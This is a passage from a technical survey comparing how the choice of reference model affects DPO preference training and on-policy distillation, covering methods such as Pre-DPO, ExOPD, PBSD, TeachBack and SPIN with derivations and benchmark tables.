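In theory, hard updates only weaken the anchor. If the student reaches its optimum before each update, each stage multiplies the probabilities it starts from by exp(r/beta). The reciprocals of the betas therefore add up, so two stages at beta 0.1 end at the same optimum as a single run at beta 0.05.

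Updating the reference had a different effect from lowering beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several betas and compared answer quality with divergence from the starting checkpoint. Fixed and updated references gave similar quality at small divergences, but the updated reference gave better answers at large ones. The student with the updated reference moved further from its starting checkpoint, but it could also move further before quality fell.

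On AlpacaEval 2, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 18.2 with ordinary DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. The official instruction-tuned version scored 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8 respectively. The DPO baselines came from another group's paper. The researchers had replicated its set-up, but differences in training details may still account for some of the fine-tuned model's nine-point gain. Direct comparisons on Pythia models gave weaker results. With soft updates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won 42.4% of dialogue comparisons against DPO and lost 32.4%. On summarisation, the 12-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often than it won with either kind of update. A moving-average anchor also gave mixed results in Wang's robot experiments, beating a fixed one on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

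### A stronger reference helps some students

Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as the reference in place of the starting checkpoint: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40. They trained the same Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B models as in their beta sweep, on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

| Beta | Mistral 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 as reference | Tulu 2 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Tulu 2 7B, Llama 3 as reference |
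|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | degenerate text | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | degenerate text | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate text | 3.29 |
| Best with own starting point as reference | 16.25 | 16.25 | 10.46 | 10.46 |

The Mistral student gained 4 points with the Mistral reference and almost matched it, but did not benefit from the much stronger Llama 3. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, gained 0.7 points with Llama 3 as the reference, but scored lower after DPO with the Mistral reference than before any DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the student, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data.

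The Mistral pair provides most of the support for this conclusion. Tulu's gain is small enough to be noise, and Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B differ in size and tokeniser. The researchers also had no measure of similarity that could have predicted the results. Still, Tulu's run with Llama 3 shows that DPO can work when the two models have different tokenisers.

An unrelated reference might do harm through the DPO weights. Its margins can differ from the student's because of formatting or style, and at a large beta those differences give some pairs almost full weight and others almost none. As beta falls, the weights even out and the reference matters less. The Mistral student did best at beta 0.01 with Llama 3 as the reference and at beta 1 with the Mistral reference. Even at beta 10, the student scored 18.74 with the Mistral reference, 11 points above its starting score. An equally strong anchor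 to the student's own checkpoint would have allowed little change.

### Pre-DPO and the reference as a data weight

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster". The method trains the student twice on the same pairs. The first run uses either ordinary DPO or SimPO, a length-normalised preference loss that has no reference. The resulting model becomes the reference for a second run, which starts again from the original student and uses DPO. Pan and colleagues argue that this "guiding" reference gives more weight to pairs the student can learn well.

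The DPO gradient supports the basic idea, because the reference affects it only through each pair's weight, σ(beta × [reference model's margin − student's margin]). When the second run begins, the difference in brackets is how much the first run raised the pair's margin, in nats. At beta 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 20 nats starts with a weight of 0.73, and a pair whose margin fell by 20 nats starts with 0.27. The second run therefore starts by giving more weight to pairs that the first run fitted well.

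This reverses the weighting in ordinary DPO, which lowers a pair's weight as the student learns it. If both runs use DPO with the same beta, a pair's weight at the start of the second run is one minus its weight at the end of the first.

But the reference also influences where training ends, which the data-weighting description leaves out. When the student's margin equals the reference's, the weight is still one half, so the student can continue past the reference. The rule for successive stages gives the combined effect of both runs on the ideal optimum. For the Llama 3.2 3B base model, the best betas were 0.005 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, equivalent to a single run at about 0.0045. This is close to the first run's beta, so a different optimum is unlikely to explain the improvement. For the instruction-tuned version, both betas were 0.05, equivalent to a single run at 0.025,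 so a weaker anchor may have contributed.

Pan and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models, each with DPO and with SimPO as the first stage. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in all eight cases, by an average of 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, seven of the eight improved. More training does not account for the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama base model scored 11.0 after two epochs of ordinary DPO and 12.5 with Pre-DPO. For the instruction-tuned model, the scores were 35.2 and 39.3.

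In another experiment, the preference data was split in half and a guide was trained on each half. For students trained on the first half, DPO scored 11.6, a guide trained on the same half raised this to 13.9, and a guide trained on the other half raised it to 12.9. For students trained on the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. Training the guide on the student's own pairs seems to help, as the weighting explanation predicts, but on the second half there was almost no benefit from either guide.

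Liu and colleagues had already tried the same procedure on Mistral 7B. With a DPO-trained copy as the reference, the score rose only from 16.2 to 16.75, at a beta of 1.

The weighting explanation also fits poorly with the results from updated references. Frequent updates keep the student close to its reference, so the weights stay near one half. Pan and colleagues note this and regard uniform weights as a disadvantage, yet soft updates improved Llama 3's results. Pan and colleagues also report higher average weights after Pre-DPO than after ordinary DPO. But in the formula, a reference that already favours the preferred answers raises the weights for any given student, so higher weights are likely whether or not training used the data better.

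### Distillation as anchored training with a built-in reward

In on-policy distillation, a reference can supply a reward without any preference labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from the usual distillation objective, which minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). Adding and subtracting the log-probability under any third model, the reference, gives

−KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student ‖ reference)

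The right-hand side is the anchored objective with beta equal to 1 and log(teacher/reference) as the reward. On-policy distillation is therefore anchored reward training in which the reward and the penalty have equal weight. When beta equals 1, the reference cancels out, so the choice of reference makes no difference.

Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor lambda:

lambda × average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student ‖ reference)

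Now the reference matters. Using the first equation to rewrite the penalty gives an equivalent form:

(lambda − 1) × average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

If lambda is above 1, dividing by lambda − 1 produces the teacher-anchored objective with

beta = 1/(lambda − 1)

When lambda is 1, beta is infinite and the objective is pure imitation. A lambda of 1.25 corresponds to a beta of 4, and a lambda of 1.5 to a beta of 2. These betas aren't comparable with those in ordinary DPO, because the reward here is a log-ratio that can reach many nats over a long answer.

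The optimal student is

p*(y) proportional to teacher's probability × (teacher's probability / reference's probability)^(lambda − 1)

When lambda is between 0 and 1, the optimum lies between the reference and the teacher. When lambda is above 1, the optimum lies beyond the teacher, in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call the general method G-OPD and the version with lambda above 1 ExOPD, for extrapolation.

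The direction depends on which model is the reference. Suppose again that a teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The student's starting checkpoint gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's base model gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Lambda | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | Student's starting checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
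| 1.25 | Teacher's base model | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Student's starting checkpoint | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Teacher's base model | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

If the teacher assigns answer A a higher probability than the student does, but the teacher's own training made A less likely, the choice of reference determines which way A moves. Extrapolating from the student raises A's probability, while extrapolating from the teacher's base model lowers it.

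For each token the student writes, the training code computes an advantage:

[log teacher − log student] + (lambda − 1) × [log teacher − log reference]

Yang and colleagues write this with the opposite sign, which is correct for code that minimises a loss. As in KDRL, each token gets credit only for its own log-ratios. When lambda is above 1, this shortcut changes the optimum slightly because it normalises the extrapolated probabilities at each token instead of over whole answers.

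DPO could in principle reach the whole-answer optimum from stored pairs if the developer used the teacher as DPO's reference, set beta to 1/(lambda − 1), and drew preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model with log(teacher/third model) as the reward. The third model would then influence the student only through the labels.

### Results when the teacher began as the student

In the first experiments, Yang and colleagues made two teachers by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO, one on mathematics and one on code. They then distilled each teacher back into the original Qwen3-4B, so the original model was both the student's starting checkpoint and the teacher's base. Distillation took 50 steps, with 1,024 answers per step.

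| Model | Mathematics, average of four competitions | Code, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain on-policy distillation (lambda 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD (lambda 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The researchers tried values of lambda from 0.25 to 1.5. Accuracy and answer length rose steadily as lambda approached 1, and answers kept getting longer above 1. The best results came at 1.25, while at 1.5 training could become unstable and scores fell. The researchers suggest that a large lambda lets the student exploit tokens with extreme log-ratios, which may reflect quirks of the two models more than good reasoning.

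Further training alone does not explain ExOPD's advantage, because another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only from 46.0 to 46.9. A single ExOPD student trained with both teachers scored 47.7 on mathematics and 62.0 on code, beating each teacher in its own subject.

ExOPD's lead over the teacher shrank when the teacher trained for longer. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9, plain distillation 51.7 and ExOPD 52.2. On code, ExOPD still led the teacher by 1.2 points.

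The theory gives one reason extrapolation might work. If the teacher is the optimum of an objective anchored to the reference, its log-ratio equals the true reward divided by the objective's beta, up to a constant. Multiplying the log-ratio by 1.25 then gives the student the optimum for a slightly weaker anchor. But Yang and colleagues trained these teachers with the KL penalty set to zero, so the log-ratio still reflects what reinforcement learning changed but need not be proportional to the reward for correct answers.

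### The teacher's base model as the reference

When the teacher is larger than the student, the student's checkpoint and the teacher's base are different models. Yang and colleagues first used the student's checkpoint as the reference, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Plain distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 8.8 to 23.1, while extrapolation (ExOPD) raised it to 25.4. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 with plain distillation and 45.3 with ExOPD. Both students remained well below the teacher's score of 59.7.

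The log-ratio of teacher to student in these runs reflects both what the teacher learned in its final training and the general gap between a large model and a small one. Using the teacher's base as the reference, which Yang and colleagues call reward correction, removes much of the gap's effect. They couldn't obtain the 30-billion-parameter teacher's base, so they tested it with their own 4-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The correction improved ExOPD's average on both mathematics and code. But the larger base model must also score every answer the student writes, and many developers release only the finished model.

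### Where extrapolation has failed

Later papers reran ExOPD as a baseline, with mixed results. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in which teacher and student share a base model. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) distilled larger teachers into students that had received only pretraining. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four teachers, each trained from the student model. All scores below are for mathematics unless marked as code, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

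| Experiment | Reference | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Shared base | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Shared base | 46.3 | 47.5 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, code | Shared base | 62.6 | 61.7 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 30B to 1.7B | Student's checkpoint | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, 8B to 4B | Teacher's base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
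| Fang and colleagues, 4B to 1.7B | Teacher's base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, 30B to 8B | Student's checkpoint | 38.9 | 33.8 | 78.4 |
| Li and colleagues, R1-Distill-1.5B | Shared base | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Shared base | 59.2 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Shared base | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Li and colleagues, Phi-4-mini | Shared base | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.0 |

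ExOPD usually beat plain distillation, but only Yang and colleagues found that it beat the teacher. The best lambda also varied. Sun and colleagues found that 1.25 was best for mathematics and 1.5 was best for code. On code, 1.25 did worse than plain distillation.

Fang and colleagues' results support using the teacher's base as the reference. ExOPD gained 4.5 and 5.8 points with it, but lost 5.1 when only the student's checkpoint was available. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains with the student's checkpoint as the reference and a teacher the same size as the student. One plausible reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues' students had already learned to follow instructions. For a student with only pretraining, the log-ratio includes every difference between a pretrained model and a fully trained one, so extrapolating it exaggerates many differences unrelated to mathematics.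 Fang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance may also have contributed.

They attribute ExOPD's failures to its fixed lambda, which does not control how far the target moves from the teacher. The same lambda has little effect at tokens where the teacher and reference nearly agree, and a large effect where they differ widely. Their method, D²-OPD, sets the distance directly. At each token, it moves the target along a weighted combination of two directions, one from the student's checkpoint to the teacher and one from the teacher's base to the teacher, until the target's KL divergence from the teacher reaches a limit, usually 1 nat. Within that limit, it can extrapolate much further than ExOPD, with an effective lambda of up to 20.

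The 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.6 with plain distillation and 47.2 with D²-OPD. About 7 points of that gain came from the other changes to the loss, since the method scored 34.2 with extrapolation turned off. Removing the hard limit on distance lowered the score by 3.9 points. The method scored 45.1 using only the student's checkpoint for the direction and 44.3 using only the teacher's base, so the choice between these two references mattered little once the method limited the distance. Excluding text generation, each training step took 15% longer than with plain distillation.

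Li and colleagues blame noise instead. ExOPD estimates the reward from the single token the student sampled, and the noise from the extra term grows with (lambda − 1)². They measured a 12.6-fold rise in the variance of the advantage between lambda 1 and lambda 2. This may explain why large values fail, but it doesn't explain why ExOPD at 1.25 finished 3 points below plain distillation on the R1-Distill model. The variance is a quadratic function of lambda, and in their measurements it was lowest near 1.14, so it stays below its value at lambda 1 until about 1.28.

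The length of training may matter more. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and ExOPD at 1.25 peaked by step 150 and then declined. Yang and colleagues trained for 50 steps in the shared-base experiments and 100 with larger teachers, and reported that more steps could reduce performance on new problems. Extrapolation was not the only problem in Li and colleagues' experiments, since plain distillation also left three of the four students below their starting scores.

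Their alternative, RIDE, extrapolates the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. At every layer, the student learns to match the teacher's activations plus a quarter of the difference between the teacher's and the base model's. The student's average score exceeded the teacher's on all four pairs, though on three of them the lead was within one standard deviation across training runs. The direction of extrapolation mattered, since RIDE scored 56.4 on R1-Distill, compared with 55.0 with a random direction of the same size and 54.5 without extrapolation. The method needs the teacher's base model, and all three models must share an architecture and tokeniser.

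Sun and colleagues keep the output probabilities but vary lambda by token. Their method, REOPD, reduces the extrapolation wherever the student and teacher disagree. If the teacher's probability for a token is about 10% above the student's, roughly half of the extrapolation remains, and at 22% above, only about 5% remains. REOPD scored 47.7 on mathematics and 63.5 on code, close to the best fixed lambda for each. It mainly saves the developer from searching for a separate lambda for every subject.

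Even with a better-controlled lambda, extrapolation can amplify a teacher's errors, because the log-ratio doesn't separate them from its skills. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made. The rarer such a mistake is in the reference, the more extrapolation amplifies it. If the reference is a student checkpoint that makes the mistake 1% of the time and the teacher makes it 20% of the time, the formula for the optimum gives a target of 36% at lambda 1.25 and 47% at lambda 1.4.

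The student may reach that target slowly. Plain on-policy distillation raised the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points in 42 steps, because a student gets little feedback on a choice it rarely makes. Most runs at lambda 1.4 also showed no increase, but the smallest Qwen3.5 student's error rate rose by 23.6 points on average (confidence interval 0 to 70). Students that already made the mistake occasionally learned it much faster. On Qwen3, tests in which the model always output its most probable token missed the inherited error, so a developer should also check sampled answers.

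### Matching the reference to the task

The settings below come from these experiments and are starting points. The first comparison in any run should be with the student's own checkpoint or with plain distillation.

| Situation | Reference to try | First setting | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs but no related stronger model | Student's starting checkpoint | Beta 0.01 to 0.1 | Little improvement if the anchor is too strong |
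| Quality falls as the student moves away from its checkpoint | Updated copy of the student | Hard update every 32 to 512 steps | Greater drift from the original model, and a second model in memory |
| Enough compute for a second run on the same pairs | Result of the first run, with the student restarted | Beta 0.05 to 0.2 | Gains of only a few points for twice the training |
| Preference pairs and a stronger model from the same base | The stronger model | Beta 1, then 0.1 and 10 | Pairs whose weights start near 0 or 1 |
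| Preference pairs and a stronger but unrelated model | Student's starting checkpoint | Beta 0.01 to 0.1 | Try the stronger model only in a short comparison run |
| The aim is to copy a teacher's token probabilities | None, because it cancels out | Lambda 1 | Errors the student already makes occasionally |
| The teacher began as the student and improved greatly | Their shared base | Lambda 1.25 for about 50 steps | Longer answers and an early peak in accuracy |
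| The teacher began as the student but improved little | None | Lambda 1 | Scores below the untouched student |
| A larger teacher whose base is available | Teacher's base | Lambda 1.25, or a limit on distance from the teacher | Cost of running a third model |
| A larger teacher whose base is unavailable | Student's checkpoint, if it already follows instructions | Lambda 1 first, then 1.25 | Loss of accuracy compared with lambda 1 |
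| A teacher with known errors that the student rarely makes | None | Lambda 1 | Error rate in sampled answers |

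## Building preference pairs from teacher and student answers

A developer who has a teacher model can build preference pairs without human labellers. The teacher and the student each answer a prompt, and the training code marks the teacher's answer as the better one. These labels record only which model wrote each answer, so they train the student to write like the teacher. To reward any other quality, such as correctness, the developer needs a checker or judge that evaluates the answers.

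### How Preference-Based Self-Distillation works

Preference-Based Self-Distillation (PBSD) is the training method that Yu and colleagues built on the teacher-anchored objective. Its teacher is the student's own starting checkpoint, with frozen weights and extra context, such as a worked solution, in the prompt. Each training step has four parts:

1. The current student answers 32 problems without the extra context.
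2. The teacher answers the same problems with it.
3. The code forms one pair per problem, with the teacher's answer preferred and the student's rejected.
4. The student takes one gradient step on the DPO loss, with the teacher as the reference model.

The updated student generates new answers at the start of the next step. Training limits both models' answers to 1,024 tokens, so the pairs for hard problems mostly consist of the beginnings of solutions.

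Yu and colleagues argue that the teacher is a poor final target, because it is only a better-informed version of the student and some of its answers are better than others. They aim instead for the optimum of the teacher-anchored objective, which reweights the teacher's answers by reward and scores at least as well as the teacher on that objective. This guarantee holds for any reward, so what the student improves at depends on the preference labels, and PBSD always labels the teacher's answer as preferred.

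### The policy these labels lead to

Yu and colleagues don't work out which policy such labels produce, so the derivation below is not from their paper. It assumes that the student can represent any distribution, that the number of pairs is unlimited, and that training runs in rounds, with the loss completely minimised in each round before the student writes new answers.

Let t(y) be the teacher's probability for an answer and s(y) the probability under the old student, the version that wrote the rejected answers. A pair in which A beats B arises when the teacher writes A and the student writes B, which has probability t(A) × s(B). The opposite label has probability t(B) × s(A). The odds in favour of A are therefore

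[t(A)/s(A)] / [t(B)/s(B)]

The Bradley–Terry model fits these odds exactly if the reward for each answer is log(t(y)/s(y)). With this reward and the teacher as the reference, the formula for the optimum gives

new student's probability is proportional to t(y) × (t(y)/s(y))^(1/beta)

This is also the target of G-OPD when the old student is its reference and lambda is 1 + 1/beta.

We can track the student over several rounds by its log-gap to the teacher, which is log(s(y)/t(y)) up to a constant for each prompt. Each round multiplies the gap by −1/beta, so its sign flips every time as the student overshoots the teacher. The gap shrinks if beta is above 1, stays the same size if beta is exactly 1, and grows if beta is below 1.

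If the student already matches the teacher, the gap stays at zero for every beta. Both models write from the same distribution, so each label is equally likely to favour either answer. The reward in these labels comes entirely from the difference between teacher and student, so it shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher. It contains no separate information about which answers are correct or helpful.

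Using the old student as the reference changes the formula to s(y) × (t(y)/s(y))^(1/beta), and each round multiplies the gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities by 1 − 1/beta. At beta 1, the student matches the teacher after one round. A larger beta closes less of the gap each round, and a beta below 0.5 makes the gap grow.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two answers, and the student starts at 0.5 for each. The table shows the student's probability for the first answer.

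| Beta | Teacher as reference, round 1 | Teacher as reference, round 2 | Old student as reference, round 1 | Old student as reference, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At beta 10, a student anchored to the teacher almost matches the teacher after one round, while a student anchored to its own earlier version barely changes and needs about 30 rounds to reach 0.79.

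Real data sets depart from the derivation's assumptions because long answers almost never repeat. Each appears once, as a winner if the teacher wrote it and as a loser if the student did. Because these labels are one-sided, a student that memorised the pairs would have no finite optimum. The derivation describes a student that generalises across similar answers.

### Small steps remove the overshoot

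PBSD's default beta is 0.1. At that value, each full round would multiply the log-gap by −10, but PBSD avoids this by taking only one gradient step before collecting new pairs.

Extending the derivation to small steps in the two-answer example shows why. When the student initially gives A a probability of 0.5, the teacher writes A and the student writes B in 40% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 10%. In the remaining half, both write the same answer and the gradients cancel. The pairs favouring A are more common, and they also get a larger weight because the student's margin for A is below the teacher's. If the student overshoots to 0.94, only 5% of new pairs favour A and 19% favour B, and the pairs favouring B now get the larger weight. On average, training on new pairs moves the student towards the teacher at any beta, and the same reasoning applies to any number of answers. The student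 overshoots when it keeps training on pairs that include answers from an earlier version of itself.

With small steps, PBSD may also be close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. For any policy, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own answers. So if every pair has about the same weight, the rejected answers contribute nothing on average, and only the gradient towards the teacher's answers remains.

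The weights in PBSD were probably almost equal. Yu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.188 per token between the 8-billion-parameter student and its teacher on the student's answers, or about 190 nats over 1,024 tokens. Even at beta 0.02, a typical pair would start with a weight of about 0.98, unless the code averages over tokens rather than summing as the formula does.

A useful control would therefore be to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers without any rejected ones. The supervised baseline in the PBSD experiments used the data set's own solutions instead. It scored 59.4 on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, below the untrained model's 61.5, but those solutions may have suited the student less well than text from its own checkpoint.

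### PBSD's results

Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 500 steps and compared PBSD with GRPO and with OPSD, a self-distillation method that directly trains the model to match the token probabilities of the same kind of teacher. The mathematics scores are averages over three competitions, with 12 answers per problem. In the tool-use test, the model must produce the correct call to a piece of software.

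| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | Direct KL matching (OPSD) | PBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 60.9 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 61.5 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| Tool use, 1.7B | 36.9 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 44.7 |
| Tool use, 4B | 45.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| Tool use, 8B | 61.3 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 72.0 |

PBSD scored highest in every row, but on mathematics its lead over direct matching was at most 1.1 points, and either method produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. The tool-use differences are larger, but the test had only 94 items. Each item is worth about a point, so PBSD's lead over GRPO at the largest size is three items.

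The evidence for stability is better. On the 2025 AIME, OPSD peaked early and then declined, while PBSD was still improving at the end of the 500 steps. In longer runs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 at step 500 and between 71.1 and 71.8 at every later checkpoint up to step 1,000. The two smaller models also stayed within about a point of their step-500 scores.

PBSD also shortened the student's answers less than OPSD did. On 11 hard AIME problems, the teacher's answers averaged 41% of the length of the untrained student's. OPSD reduced the student's answers to 45% of their original length, and PBSD reduced them to 67%. Yu and colleagues take the longer answers as a sign that the student still explores alternatives, but a student that had copied less of the teacher's style would also write longer answers.

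The remaining tests used the 4-billion-parameter model, and few of the changes made much difference:

| Setting | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Beta 0.02 | 64.1 |
| Beta 0.05 | 64.0 |
| Beta 0.1 (default) | 63.7 |
| Beta 0.3 | 63.3 |
| Beta 0.5 | 63.1 |
| Larger teacher (14B) without extra context, default beta | 63.6 |

The same default setting scored 64.0 in the main experiment, so gaps of a few tenths mean little. A twenty-five-fold change in beta moved the average by only one point. This would make sense if the weights were nearly equal, because beta would then mostly rescale the gradient, which the AdamW optimiser largely undoes. It would be surprising if beta set the balance between reward and imitation. Every beta value tested was below 1, so the experiment doesn't show what a strong anchor to the teacher would do.

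Yu and colleagues argue that a pair carries the most information when the two models' margins are similar, and very little when they are far apart, so a teacher made from the student's own checkpoint should be easier to learn from. The larger teacher was further from the student, at 0.258 per token, but the student learned equally well from it. Refreshing the teacher from the student every five steps gave a score of 63.4, compared with 64.0 for a fixed teacher. Giving the teacher only the final answer, without the worked solution, lowered the score by less than half a point.

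An independent test did not reproduce the gains. *TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran PBSD as a baseline for its own method on the same three Qwen3 models. PBSD's mathematics averages were 52.9, 75.0 and 77.9, against 53.2, 75.4 and 77.4 before training. The test used different training problems, 300 steps and a learning rate one fifth as large. OPSD also gained almost nothing in this set-up, so the cause may be the training recipe rather than a weakness specific to PBSD.

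### Labels by author also reward style

If the labels always favour the teacher, the student learns every difference between the two models, whether or not it makes answers better. Ji and colleagues measured some of these differences by giving 256 mathematics problems to a 4-billion-parameter model, with varying amounts of the solution in the prompt.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
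|---|---|---|
| Problem only (student) | 79.9% | 7,459 |
| Last half of the solution, presented as working notes | 88.3% | 3,606 |
| Full solution, with a prompt modelled on PBSD's | 99.1% | 1,314 |

The teacher with the full solution is far more accurate, but its answers are less than a fifth as long. If the two models' errors were independent, only about 21% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other 79%, the label could reward only differences such as length and style. With the half-solution teacher, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer would be about 27%, and in about a third of those the label would favour the wrong answer. Both models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the real share of informative pairs is probably lower.

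*TeachBack* tries to offset this by adding a second set of labels. The teacher's answer is preferred when the prompt contains only the problem, and the student's is preferred when the prompt also contains the notes. The teacher and student share the same weights, so the second comparison trains the teacher to explore and check its work as the student does. Both comparisons use the starting checkpoint as the reference, and the labels don't depend on whether an answer is right.

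A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% on mathematics before training. Training on teacher-preferred labels alone lowered its score to 45.4% and made its answers shorter. Training on the reversed labels alone raised its score to 54.0%, even though these labels mark the less accurate student's answers as better. In the main comparison, which gave the reversed labels three quarters of the weight on mathematics, *TeachBack* beat the untrained models by 2.2 to 4.3 points. The result for teacher-preferred labels comes from one small model, but it shows that copying a more accurate teacher can make a student less accurate.

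### Anchoring to the teacher, the student or both

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, used the same kind of labels for general conversation and varied the reference. They first fine-tuned each student on the teacher's answers, then trained it on about 50,000 pairs. One version used the student's fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference and another used the teacher. The third, daDPO, used both, with a separate strength for each:

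reward − beta1 × KL(student ‖ checkpoint) − beta2 × KL(student ‖ teacher)

The optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the two references, multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

checkpoint^(beta1/(beta1 + beta2)) × teacher^(beta2/(beta1 + beta2)) × exp(reward/(beta1 + beta2))

This is ordinary DPO with beta equal to beta1 + beta2 and a weighted average of the two models' margins as the reference margin. The derivation for PBSD extends to this case. If the checkpoint also wrote the rejected answers, a full round multiplies the log-gap to the teacher by (beta1 − 1)/(beta1 + beta2). Adding a teacher anchor therefore helps most when beta1 is large and the student would otherwise hardly move.

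The table gives AlpacaEval scores, the percentage of comparisons a model wins against an older OpenAI model. Pruning means removing part of a network's weights.

| Student | Teacher | After fine-tuning | Checkpoint as reference | Teacher as reference | Both (daDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, 20% pruned | Vicuna 7B | 44.0 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Vicuna 7B, 50% pruned | Vicuna 7B | 8.7 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
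| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 41.2 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 65.7 |

Compared with using the checkpoint, using the teacher alone worked worst for the heavily pruned student and the student from another model family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student's own checkpoint keeps training stable when the two models are very different. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a stronger reference helps only when it resembles the student. Using both was best in every row, but many of the differences are no larger than the test's standard error of one to two points. The researchers also had more chances to find a good setting for daDPO because they tuned two strengths instead of one.

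On prompts like those in training, GPT-4o preferred the 1.5-billion-parameter daDPO student to its teacher more often than the reverse, by 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rankings gave the student information the teacher lacked. Another possible explanation, based on the derivation, is that one round can move the student past the teacher by exaggerating the differences between them, which helps the student if the judge favours those differences. The advantage didn't extend to AlpacaEval, where the teacher scored 93.1 and the student 81.5.

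### SPIN and answers from a data set

An earlier method, SPIN, takes its preferred answers from an existing fine-tuning data set (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). In each round, the student answers the data set's prompts, and SPIN labels the data set's answers as better. It then trains the student on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the student from the previous round as the reference.

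They prove that the update rule for this case is the old-student formula above, with the data set's distribution in place of the teacher's. They also prove that training stops changing the student once it matches the data, and they acknowledge that this limits what the student can achieve.

The preferred answers in SPIN came from UltraChat, a data set of dialogues generated with OpenAI models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human. SPIN therefore trained the student on answers from a teacher whose probabilities were unavailable, so that teacher could not be used as the reference.

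The starting model had already trained on this data, and further fine-tuning on it gained less than 1%. SPIN raised the model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later rounds added less. Training for more epochs in the first round didn't match the result of a second round, perhaps because the student needs to generate new answers to show how it still differs from the data. After two rounds, SPIN outperformed a model trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. Imitation can therefore help as much as judged preferences while the student is still far from its target.

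### Labels from a verifier

Labels can add a reward when they depend on what an answer contains. How often each model writes an answer then determines only which pairs appear in the data, and no longer how they are labelled.

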